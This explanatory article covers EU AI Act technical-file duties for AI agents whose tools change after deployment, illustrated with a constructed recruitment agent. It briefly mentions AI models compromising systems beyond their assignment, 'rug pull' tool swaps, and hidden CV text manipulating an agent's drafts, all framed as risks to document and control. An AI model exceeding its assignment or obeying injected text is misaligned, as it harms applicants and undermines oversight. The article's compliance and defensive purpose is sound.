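# Technical documentation duties for AI systems whose tools change after deployment

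## Technical files and tools that change

European product-safety law requires a product's maker to describe its design, tests and risks in technical documentation, or a technical file, before selling it. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, extends this duty to AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies increasingly build such systems as agents, which use outside software to search databases, send emails and book meetings. That software can change after the maker has finished the file. A customer may connect another database, an employee may switch on web search, or a supplier may rewrite a service without telling anyone. The file then describes a somewhat different system from the one in use, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

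### What a technical file is for

According to the European Union's *Preparing technical documentation*, a guidance page for manufacturers, the file must demonstrate that the product meets every applicable EU requirement. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can ask to see it, usually for ten years after the product reaches the market. Under the same guidance, the file should also list the critical components and materials that affect the evidence of compliance. This list matters because if a kettle maker, for example, changes the thermostat, the old test report no longer describes the kettle being made.

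The AI Act takes the same approach to software. Most of its documentation duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. These duties apply in full only to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act or in certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under Article 11, the provider must draw up the technical file before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The file must show that the system complies, clearly enough for an authority to check.

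For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment before sale without an outside body. This assessment is the procedure that shows a system meets the legal requirements. The provider mainly examines its own technical file, but it also checks its quality management system and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with the file. A tool missing from the file will therefore tend to be missing from the assessment too.

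Once the system is running, the technical file also provides a baseline for judging later changes. This assessed baseline is the version and configuration that the assessment covered. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Applying that test requires a record of what the initial assessment covered. It also requires the provider's documents, because Osborne Clarke's text of Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specified in the instructions, the sales materials and the technical file.

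The technical file is one step in a sequence that EU law also uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislation sets essential requirements, which for high-risk AI include risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider designs the system to meet them, often by following harmonised standards, which are voluntary but give a presumption of conformity. The provider then writes the file and completes the conformity assessment, either alone or with a notified body, an outside organisation designated by the state. Next it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. The CE marking on the product or its documents shows buyers and authorities that these steps are complete. After sale, the provider monitors the system's performance, corrects faults, and repeats the assessment if the system changes substantially.

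The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents were in wide use, and the high-risk duties will begin to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: that a system's boundary can be drawn at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the parties have clearly separate roles. They consider these assumptions workable for much conventional AI but brittle for agents. The criticism is only partly fair, because the legislators did expect some change. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and Article 43 does not require a provider to reassess a learning system for changes that the provider described in advance. But a customer connecting a new database is different from a model continuing to learn in ways its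 provider planned for.

### How an agent calls a tool

The Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes one as an AI system that plans, works through several steps without asking permission for each, changes things outside itself and adjusts to the results. The paper identifies the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. A language model produces output, mostly text, and cannot open a calendar without a tool. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the tools, memory, instructions and permissions.

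A tool is a function outside the model that the system can call, such as a search or a database query. The *Architecture overview* in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard, describes a call to a weather service. Before the model receives any question, the harness places a definition of each available tool in the model's context, the text the model works from. One definition contains the name "weather_current", a plain-English sentence describing what the tool does, and an input schema. The schema is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts, here a required location and an optional choice of units.

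When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a short structured message with the tool's name, the city and the units. The harness passes this message to the program behind the tool, which returns the text "68°F, partly cloudy." The harness adds that text to the context, and the model continues, perhaps with another call.

The model works from the tool's description, not its code, so someone can change when the agent uses the tool by rewriting the description, without changing the model. The tool's output can also change if someone rewrites its code, and the definition in the context may stay the same.

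*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects some evidence of how much a model's surroundings alter what it does, using comparisons that hold the model fixed. On the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 21.5% in a harness built for those tasks and 6.7% in a general-purpose harness. In a more controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks, a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. On safety, OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, though this was a preliminary result on one in-house evaluation.

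These harnesses differed in more than their tools, and most of the evidence comes from coding, so the figures do not show how one extra connector would affect a recruitment system. But they are good reason to doubt that testing the model is enough to test the whole system.

### How a tool list changes during use

The Model Context Protocol gives developers a common format for linking agents to outside services, as an alternative to writing each link by hand. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The owner of a service runs a "server" that offers tools, and any agent application that follows the protocol can connect to it through a link called a connector. The application requests each server's list of tools and merges the lists into one registry for the model. The protocol's July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion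 downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users, but it indicates that such connections have become common.

The Model Context Protocol's specification for tools allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorisation, so two colleagues using the same agent and server may have different tools. The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol. Each request is now independent, and the protocol has no equivalent of a user's conversation with an agent for which the list could be fixed.

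One way for an application to learn of a change is to subscribe to notifications, which the Model Context Protocol documentation describes as opt-in and "best effort", with no guarantee that every one arrives. The notification in the documentation's example indicates only that the tool list has changed, so the application has to fetch the list again to find out how. It can then update the model's available tools in the middle of a conversation.

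The other way is an expiry time. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) set out the rule that the protocol adopted. The server attaches a period, five minutes in the worked example, during which the application may treat its copy of the list as fresh. The server may still change the list sooner. If the application then fails to fetch a new copy, it may keep using the old one. These are sensible engineering choices, borrowed from how browsers store web pages. But the agent's list and the server's list can differ for a while, so documentation should state which of the two it shows.

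A tool's definition also identifies the tool only weakly. Under the Model Context Protocol's specification, the definition contains a name, an input schema and optional fields such as a description, a display title and an output schema. It doesn't include a version number for the tool or a fingerprint of its code. Names only have to be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". A technical file that lists only the name "search" therefore doesn't establish which tool the provider tested.

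### Five ways the tools change

The provider may ship the change itself in an update. The Act fits this case best, because the company that makes the change also holds the technical file, and the Act already requires it to have procedures for managing modifications.

An administrator at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, may connect a new service. The provider may not know which services its customers have connected, even if it built the settings page used to connect them.

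An individual user may add a tool, often through a personal account with an outside service. The system then differs from one employee to the next, and the deployer's IT department may know as little about the added tools as the provider does.

The agent may find a tool in a registry, a searchable catalogue of available services, or write new code and run it. Gertler and colleagues report that the most advanced coding agents already write parts of their own harness, so the tools can change within a single run. Their account of the harness is based on coding agents, and they treat its application to other kinds of work as an open hypothesis. When an agent changes its tools during a run, there may be no human decision for anyone to date and sign.

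Lastly, a tool's operator may change the tool without changing its name. This requires no action by the provider or the deployer, and comparing yesterday's tool list with today's may not reveal the change. Security researchers call the hostile version a "rug pull", in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but remains trusted. When an honest operator improves a service, the tool in use also differs from the one that was tested.

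Some real cases will fall into more than one of these categories. An administrator might approve a catalogue from which users then choose, for instance, or the provider might operate some of the tools itself. The distinctions are still useful because they show who knows about a change and who can document it. They do not determine how much the change matters. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's regulatory profile depends on the field in which it works, the kinds of outside action it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. A single new connector can alter the last two, whoever adds it.

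### The recruitment agent: a constructed example

In this hypothetical example, a software vendor (the provider) sells a recruitment agent to an employer (the deployer). The agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts emails to applicants. Nannini and colleagues list the same activities for recruitment agents in general and classify them as high-risk under the Act.

When the vendor assessed the agent, the agent had access to four tools: the applicant database, a document reader that summarises CVs, a calendar and email. An outside company operates the document reader. The technical file describes these tools and the tests the vendor ran with them. The vendor signed the declaration of conformity, and the employer began using the agent. Five changes follow, but the underlying model stays the same.

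| What changes | Who makes the change | What the agent's tool list shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The calendar tool receives an update | The vendor | The same name, possibly with a new description or schema |
| The agent gains access to the staff performance-review database | The employer's HR department | A new entry for everyone with permission to use it |
| The agent gains web search | One recruiter | A new entry for that recruiter only |
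| The agent calls a video-interview analysis service that it found in a registry | The agent, during a task | A new entry, which may vanish when the task ends |
| The document reader summarises CVs differently | The company that operates the document reader | No difference |

The vendor knows about the calendar update because it shipped it. Whether it learns of the other four changes depends on what its software records and what the employer and the document reader's operator choose to report. The system has used or can now use seven tools. The file describes four, and two of those have changed since the vendor tested them.

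## Finding out which duties apply and who holds them

To find out whether the AI Act requires a technical file for an agent, a company has to work out whether the system is high-risk, when the rules start to apply to it, and who counts as its provider. A new tool can change any of these answers. The company's location matters much less. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 2 covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so a California vendor with one customer in Lyon is within the Act. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

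### Whether the system is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second is through the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

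The European Union's July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, commonly known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the product route. Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery is now largely outside the Act, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For several other regulated products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because sectoral law already gives the same protection. A maker of lifts with AI safety components, for example, can't yet be certain of all its duties.

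The use route is more settled. One entry in Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Another covers systems intended for deciding promotions and dismissals or monitoring workers' performance. The recruitment agent falls under the first entry, and connecting it to the staff performance-review database could also bring it under the second.

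Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
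- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

An agent that only books interviews would have a good case for the exemption. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using automated processing of their data to evaluate their personal characteristics. Ranking candidates on their CVs very likely counts as profiling.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the reasoning on request. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to document. Authorities can overrule the provider's classification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), concludes that a lot depends on how robust and well documented the original reasoning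 is. For an agent, the record should name the tools that the reasoning assumes. If a customer connects a CV-scoring service to an interview scheduler, the description used to justify the exemption is no longer accurate.

### General-purpose agents and exclusions in the terms of service

An agent's classification depends on its intended purpose, but many agents are sold as general assistants with no particular use in mind. One line in the terms of service, such as "not for use in recruitment", may not be enough to keep such an agent outside the high-risk rules.

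The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. This would apply especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Any limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

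The draft's general principles contain no separate test for agents, so the same test applies to agents and chat assistants. The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes that define which technologies a notified body may assess. Still, the draft's reference to capabilities matters more for agents, because tools add capabilities. A vendor whose catalogue includes a connector to applicant-tracking software will probably struggle to argue that recruitment was never part of the product's purpose.

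CERRE describes a harder case, in which a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates but rank the candidates themselves. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

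The Commission's draft would often make the assistant's vendor responsible instead, if the vendor had marketed it for everything. If the vendor had consistently excluded recruitment, the company might be the one that changed the purpose. Which of them has to write the technical file can therefore depend on how well the vendor excluded that use.

The guidelines have missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026. They will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the draft, separate guidelines will cover Article 25, which allocates responsibility among companies. In June 2026 CERRE still described those guidelines, and others on substantial modification, as in preparation. A provider should check for final versions before relying on any of this. It should also ignore the draft's passage on systems already on the market, which repeats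 a cut-off date that the Omnibus has since replaced.

### When the duties start, and systems already on sale

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Article 25 of the Act follows the same timetable.

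Article 111 gives systems already on sale a grace period. The Act applies to them only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the relevant date. The Omnibus clarifies that a system qualifies if the first unit of its type and model reached the market before that date. If a vendor lawfully sells its first copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the agent to new customers without meeting the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. The provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

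This arrangement suits a product with a stable design better than an agent. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a system sold before the cut-off may never have had an initial conformity assessment to compare the change with. A vendor that wants to use the grace period would be wise to keep a description of the agent and its tools dated just before the cut-off. Article 111 doesn't require this, but without it the vendor will find it hard to show that the design has not changed.

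The effect of a change made by a customer is also uncertain. Article 111 does not specify who must have made the change, while the Omnibus's explanatory recital places the resulting obligation on the provider. If one employer's new connector amounted to a significant design change, ending the grace period for all the vendor's other customers would be harsh. A more sensible reading would confine the effect to that employer's copy and use Article 25 to determine who is now its provider.

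### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

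Article 25 allows the companies to divide the duties differently by contract after a rebranding, but does not provide for this in the other two cases. A clause in which the vendor accepts responsibility for compliance may help an employer recover its costs, but it would not by itself stop the employer from becoming the provider.

A company can become a provider without altering the vendor's code. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool around it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

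In another example, closer to the recruitment agent, a retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then need its own technical file and conformity assessment for the system.

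The vendor can influence in advance whether its customers become providers because, as CERRE observes, providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. Assessing an agent with a wide range of connectors takes more work before sale, but it makes customers less likely to become providers by using those connectors. If the vendor assesses only four tools, it saves money, but its customers carry more of the risk and may not realise it.

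### What the original provider must hand over

Once a customer has become the provider in one of these ways, the vendor is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". The word "specific" suggests that it remains the provider of the unmodified copies that other customers use. The vendor must cooperate closely with the new provider, and the European Union's amendment spells out what this includes where relevant:

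- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This list addresses part of a complaint CERRE made shortly before the amendment was adopted, that nobody could tell how much help a new provider was entitled to. It does not specify how much detail is enough or how far a vendor can withhold trade secrets, which Article 25 also protects. The Omnibus also added breaches of these duties to Article 99(4), under which large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

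The vendor is excused if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This wording suits a general-purpose assistant, but it is a poor fit for the recruitment agent, which was high-risk from the start and so cannot become high-risk. On a natural reading, the vendor of a high-risk system cannot use this excuse to refuse help to a customer that has substantially modified it.

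All of this assumes that the vendor knows about the modification. CERRE finds no direct duty on a third party that modifies a system to notify the original provider. A customer that intends to comply will normally have to ask the vendor for the documentation, so the vendor will learn of the change. But if the customer doesn't realise that it has become a provider, the vendor may go on treating itself as responsible for a system that has changed without its knowledge, and neither company has a file that describes the modified system.

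Other rules partly close this gap. A customer that becomes a provider must register its high-risk system in the EU database, but it will do so only if it knows it has become one. Deployers must monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents to the provider, and these reports could reveal a new tool after something has gone wrong. Deployers must also take measures to follow the system's instructions for use, so a vendor can list the permitted connectors there and ask customers to report any others. It is less clear whether a vendor must actively look for modifications, and CERRE doubts that a company serving many customers through an API could observe every downstream use.

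### What the suppliers of tools owe

The companies that operate an agent's tools have duties too. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for the system must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The vendor of the recruitment agent would need such an agreement with the company that operates the agent's document reader.

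*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the CERRE paper on modifications, sets out what such agreements could contain. A supplier might describe the tool's purpose, known risks, performance and testing, and state which version the information covers. The provider should be able to ask questions when it investigates a fault. The supplier also has to share some information without being asked, because a provider can't ask about an update it doesn't know about. For the document reader, the most useful clause would probably be a promise to announce changes before making them.

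Suppliers only have to provide what the provider needs for compliance. Schnurr suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more about a tool that strongly influences the system's risks. On that basis, the provider would be justified in asking far more about the document reader, which shapes the information the model receives about every candidate, than about the calendar.

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption rarely covers web services because, as Schnurr notes, they are often free to use but seldom come under an open-source licence. If a developer publishes a connector's code under such a licence but the service behind it belongs to a company that publishes nothing, only the connector's developer would be exempt. Even when a third party is exempt,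 the provider still has to show that the whole system complies.

Written agreements are hardest to obtain for services that an agent first contacts while it is running. The operator of a search engine may not know that a recruitment system is sending it queries, and Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible in such cases. He proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Those suppliers would then obtain information from their own suppliers. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew about such a use and had accepted it.

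The text partly supports this reading. Recital 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, refers to tools and services "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which does not describe a website that the agent finds for itself. But the article is broader and covers tools "used or integrated" in the system. The proposal would also favour suppliers of digital services. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, which may be relevant, although the views are Schnurr's own.

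I think the more serious difficulty is with tools that customers add.

The vendor would get information through its contracts with suppliers, but when the employer connects a service itself, the employer holds the contract. Unless connecting the service makes the employer the provider, the vendor still needs information from a supplier it has no agreement with, and Article 25(4) does not require the employer to collect it.

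### When an agent enters a high-risk use by its own actions

Article 25(1) assumes that a person or organisation modifies the system or changes its purpose. CERRE considers this assumption ill-suited to agents that can plan and use outside tools. A general-purpose agent with access to a company's information systems might start doing something that would be high-risk in a purpose-built product as part of a broader task. For instance, a manager might ask it to staff a project, and it might compare employees' performance records to choose the team, even though nobody decided to deploy it for evaluating workers.

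Read literally, the Act may not settle the question. The intended purpose comes from the provider's documents, so the agent's conduct alone doesn't change it. The agent cannot hold the duties itself, because a provider must be a person, company or other body. The Commission's draft would help if the vendor had marketed the agent for general use without consistent exclusions, because evaluating workers would then already be part of its intended purpose. If the vendor had properly excluded such uses, responsibility would depend on whether the manager's request, or the company's decision to give the agent access to the records, counts as changing the purpose. CERRE asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in which it acts.

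### Who holds the duties for the recruitment agent

The table applies these rules to the five changes in the recruitment example, assuming that the high-risk duties already apply. Where the answer depends on whether a change is substantial, the table gives both answers.

| Change | Who acted | Who may hold the provider's duties | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar update | The vendor | The vendor | None about who is responsible |
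| Performance-review database | The employer's HR department | The employer if the change is substantial, otherwise the vendor | Whether the vendor ever learns of it |
| Web search | One recruiter | The employer if the change is substantial, otherwise the vendor | Whether the recruiter's choice counts as the employer's |
| Video-interview analysis | The agent | The vendor or the employer | Whether anyone "made" the modification |
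| Rewritten document reader | The outside company that operates it | Probably the vendor | Whether the outside company could count as a third party that modified the system |

The recruiter uses the agent under the employer's authority, so the employer is more likely than the recruiter to be the provider if adding web search counts as a substantial modification. An employer that lets staff add tools freely takes a legal risk that it could reduce by changing a setting.

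The parties most likely to hold the duties for the video service are the vendor, which built an agent that can search a registry, and the employer, if it switched that ability on. More urgently, if the service infers candidates' emotions from their faces or voices, it may fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has applied since February 2025.

The company that runs the document reader changed its own service, and it would be hard to justify treating it as the new provider of a recruitment system it does not control. The vendor chose to include the reader and should have a written agreement with that company. If the agreement does not require the company to announce changes, the vendor remains responsible for a change it had no way of knowing about.

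The employer keeps its duties as a deployer, whoever the provider is. It must monitor the agent's operation, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell candidates that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. If the employer is a public body, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and update that assessment when its details change, as they easily could when a tool is added.

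The supervising authority depends partly on who built the model. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor if the vendor, or another company in its group, developed the general-purpose model inside the agent. Otherwise a national authority does. An employer outside that group remains under national supervision, so a disagreement over who modified the agent could come before two authorities.

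## Writing the technical file when tools can be added

The provider of a high-risk system must write a technical file, and Article 11 of the AI Act requires it to contain at least the information listed in Annex IV. The Annex does not mention agents, and the word "tools" appears in it only once, in a passage on how the provider developed the system. Still, most of what an authority would want to know about an agent's tools fits under one of its headings. The harder part is keeping that information accurate after customers start adding connectors.

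### Starting with an inventory

Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider's first task, before describing the architecture, is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They reason that most agents have much the same architecture, a language model that calls tools, so a diagram of it reveals little about which legal duties apply. The same design can screen CVs, which is high-risk, or summarise meeting notes, which in their view triggers only transparency duties.

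For the recruitment agent's email tool, the external action is sending a message. Data flows from the applicant database through the model to the employer's mail service, which is the connected system. The people affected are mainly the applicants, who may not know that software wrote to them. The email tool would appear on an architecture diagram as a box much like the calendar's.

The provider can complete this inventory only for tools it knows about. For connectors that customers add, it can instead list what the harness allows, for example that an administrator can connect any outside service, that the service may receive applicants' data, and that the agent may act through it without approval. A provider alarmed by this list can still change the harness before writing the rest of the file. The architecture determines whether the harness can enforce the limits that the file describes.

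### The general description

Point 1 of Annex IV, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires a general description of the system, starting with its intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. A version number normally tracks the provider's own releases, so it stays the same if the employer connects the performance-review database, even though the agent can then do more. The vendor could give each customer's configuration its own identifier, but the Annex doesn't require this.

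Point 1(b) is the most useful item for documenting tools. It covers how the system interacts, or "can be used to interact", with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. A vendor whose agent accepts any Model Context Protocol server therefore has to describe that ability, even if the agent ships with only four tools.

Other items cover the system's own components, and the Act does not specify whether an agent's tools count as components or as outside software. For the email tool, it seems sensible to describe the vendor's code, which prepares each message, as a component and the employer's mail service, which delivers it, as outside software. The document reader belongs with the components even though another company runs it, because the ranking depends on its summaries.

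Point 1(c) requires the file to list the versions of relevant software and any requirements for updating them. Tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol have no version number, so the provider has to create its own reference. It can record the connector's release number, the date of testing and a fingerprint of the definition. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the definition's text, and it changes if anyone edits that text. The update requirements can include a rule that the harness blocks a new release until the vendor has tested it.

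The rest of point 1 covers things like hardware, the forms in which the provider sells the system and the user interface. If the interface has a page where users can add connectors, the description should include it.

### Components, data and oversight

Point 2(a) covers the development process, including "tools provided by third parties" and how the provider integrated them. This includes a service that the vendor built in, such as the document reader, but not a connector that a customer adds later, because the connector played no part in development.

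Vendors can struggle to complete this item even for components they chose themselves. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a partner bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for developers of a recruitment system that uses another company's language model. They conclude that such developers may not get the technical information they need from the model's supplier. They base this on a legal analysis and a simplified example rather than a survey of vendors, but the same problem is likely with any tool that another company operates.

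Point 2(b) requires the file to describe the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. For the recruitment agent, one assumption might be that it uses only what applicants submit. If the file states this, it will be obvious that the assumption no longer holds when someone connects the performance-review database.

Under point 2(c), the file must explain how the software components feed into each other. In the recruitment pipeline that Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. An error in extraction can affect every later step. An agent may not follow a fixed sequence, since the model selects which tool to call next. The file can still specify which results may pass between tools. For example, the vendor might let a CV's text influence the wording of an email but never its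 recipient.

Point 2(d), on training data, matters less for tools than point 3, which requires specifications for input data where appropriate. The Act's definition of input data includes data the system acquires itself, so search results and document summaries count. If the employer controls that data, Article 26 requires the employer to ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

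Point 2(e) requires an assessment of human oversight. Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system or to specify measures for the deployer to carry out. It also requires a way to stop the system safely, but stopping the system can't recall an email it has already sent. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is inadequate where it leaves an unacceptable risk, so the file should specify which tools need a person's approval before each use. A recruiter who approves 200 emails in an afternoon may not read many of them, however, which is an example of what Article 14 calls automation bias.

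### Tests and security

Point 2(g) requires the test procedures, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. This suits a system with a fixed set of tools, but if customers can switch each of seven tools on or off, there are 128 possible combinations, and few vendors will test them all. Each report should therefore name the tools connected during the test, so that readers don't assume the result applies to every combination.

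Point 2(h) consists of the words "cybersecurity measures put in place", so the detail has to come from Article 15, which requires the system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that must not delete files should reach them through an interface that does not offer deletion, because an instruction in the prompt is not a security control. The technical file should therefore record what each tool can do and where the software enforces the limit.

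Tools also need to be assessed in combination. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority adopted a rule of thumb that an agent should have human oversight if it does all three of these things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting people. The recruitment agent reads CVs from strangers, holds applicants' records and can email applicants. Each tool might look acceptable alone, but the combination is a strong reason to have a recruiter approve the emails.

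### Where the Annex allows for change

Annex IV allows for some change. The provider can describe pre-determined changes under point 2(f), and point 9 requires it to include its plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Point 6 requires a description of relevant changes "made by the provider", which is the clearest sign that the drafters had a more stable product in mind. Of the five changes in the recruitment example, only the calendar update clearly fits. A vendor that learns of the other four should still record them, because the file must show that the system complies, and points 4 and 5 require suitable performance measures and a description of risk management.

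The Commission can amend Annex IV through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if technical progress makes the documentation inadequate. It could use this power to require a list of tools or a record of customers' connectors without going through the full legislative process.

### Three ways to describe the tools

The Act doesn't specify how to describe tools that may change. A provider can list every tool, define a class of permitted tools by its limits, or describe in general terms what customers can connect.

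| Description | What an assessor can verify | What it costs the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list: the file names every tool, and the harness blocks all others | Whether each tool has a test report, and whether the running agent has only the listed tools | An entry and tests for each tool, a revision for each addition, and complaints from customers who want other connectors |
| Class defined by limits: the harness admits any tool that meets the conditions in the file | Whether the harness enforces the conditions, and how the agent performs with a sample of permitted tools, including the riskiest | Software to enforce the conditions, a procedure for admitting tools, and an argument that the sample represents the class |
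| Open description: the file mentions only that customers can connect outside services | Whether the connection mechanism works, but not how the agent performs with any particular service | Little writing at first, but weak evidence of compliance and a poor basis for arguing later that the provider foresaw a new tool |

Nannini and colleagues accept that an agent may choose tools from a documented catalogue, as long as the provider has foreseen, tested and documented such choices and assessed their risks. A closed list or a well-defined class of tools can meet those conditions. An open-ended description is unlikely to, because nobody can test an unidentified service.

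The definition of a tool class needs to limit what data the tools touch, what actions they may take, and whom they affect, and to specify whether a person can undo those actions. For the recruitment agent, a class of calendar tools might cover tools that only read and write interview slots, receive no information about an applicant except a name, affect only the applicant and the interviewers, and let a recruiter cancel any booking. An assessor could try to connect a calendar service that also requests CVs and check that the harness refuses it.

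Limits on a tool's actions must be combined with limits on the data it brings in and sends out. Web search only reads, so it would pass any test of reversibility, but an old news story it finds about an applicant could change the ranking.

The best arrangement for the recruitment agent is probably a closed list for any tool that supplies information about applicants or contacts them, and a class for calendars and similar conveniences. This would keep the list manageable, since an entry like the one below has more than 200 words and separate entries for a catalogue of 200 connectors would need more than 40,000 words.

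### An entry for the email tool

The following entry is invented, like the rest of the recruitment example. The right-hand column lists the Annex IV points that each row helps to address.

| Field | Entry | Annex IV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | "send_applicant_email". The vendor develops and hosts it. It sends messages through the employer's mail service. | 1(b), 2(c) |
| Version | Release 2.3.1, definition fingerprint 9f41c7, tested 14 September 2027 | 1(c) |
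| Purpose | Interview invitations, requests for missing documents and notices of the outcome | 2(b) |
| Permitted action | Sending one plain-text message to the address in the applicant's record, after approval | 3 |
| Blocked actions | Reading, deleting or forwarding mail, adding recipients and attaching files. The mail service gives the tool permission only to send, and the vendor's server rejects attachments and other recipients. | 2(h) |
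| Data | The tool receives the applicant's name and address, the job title, any interview time and the message text. It returns the delivery status. | 3 |
| People affected | Applicants, and the recruiter whose name appears on the message | 3, 5 |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a sent message. A recruiter can send a correction. | 5 |
| Human oversight | A recruiter sees the recipient and full text and approves, edits or rejects each message. An administrator can switch the tool off. | 2(e), 3 |
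| Main risks | A rejection goes to the wrong applicant, the model invents an interview time, or hidden text in a CV manipulates the draft. | 5 |
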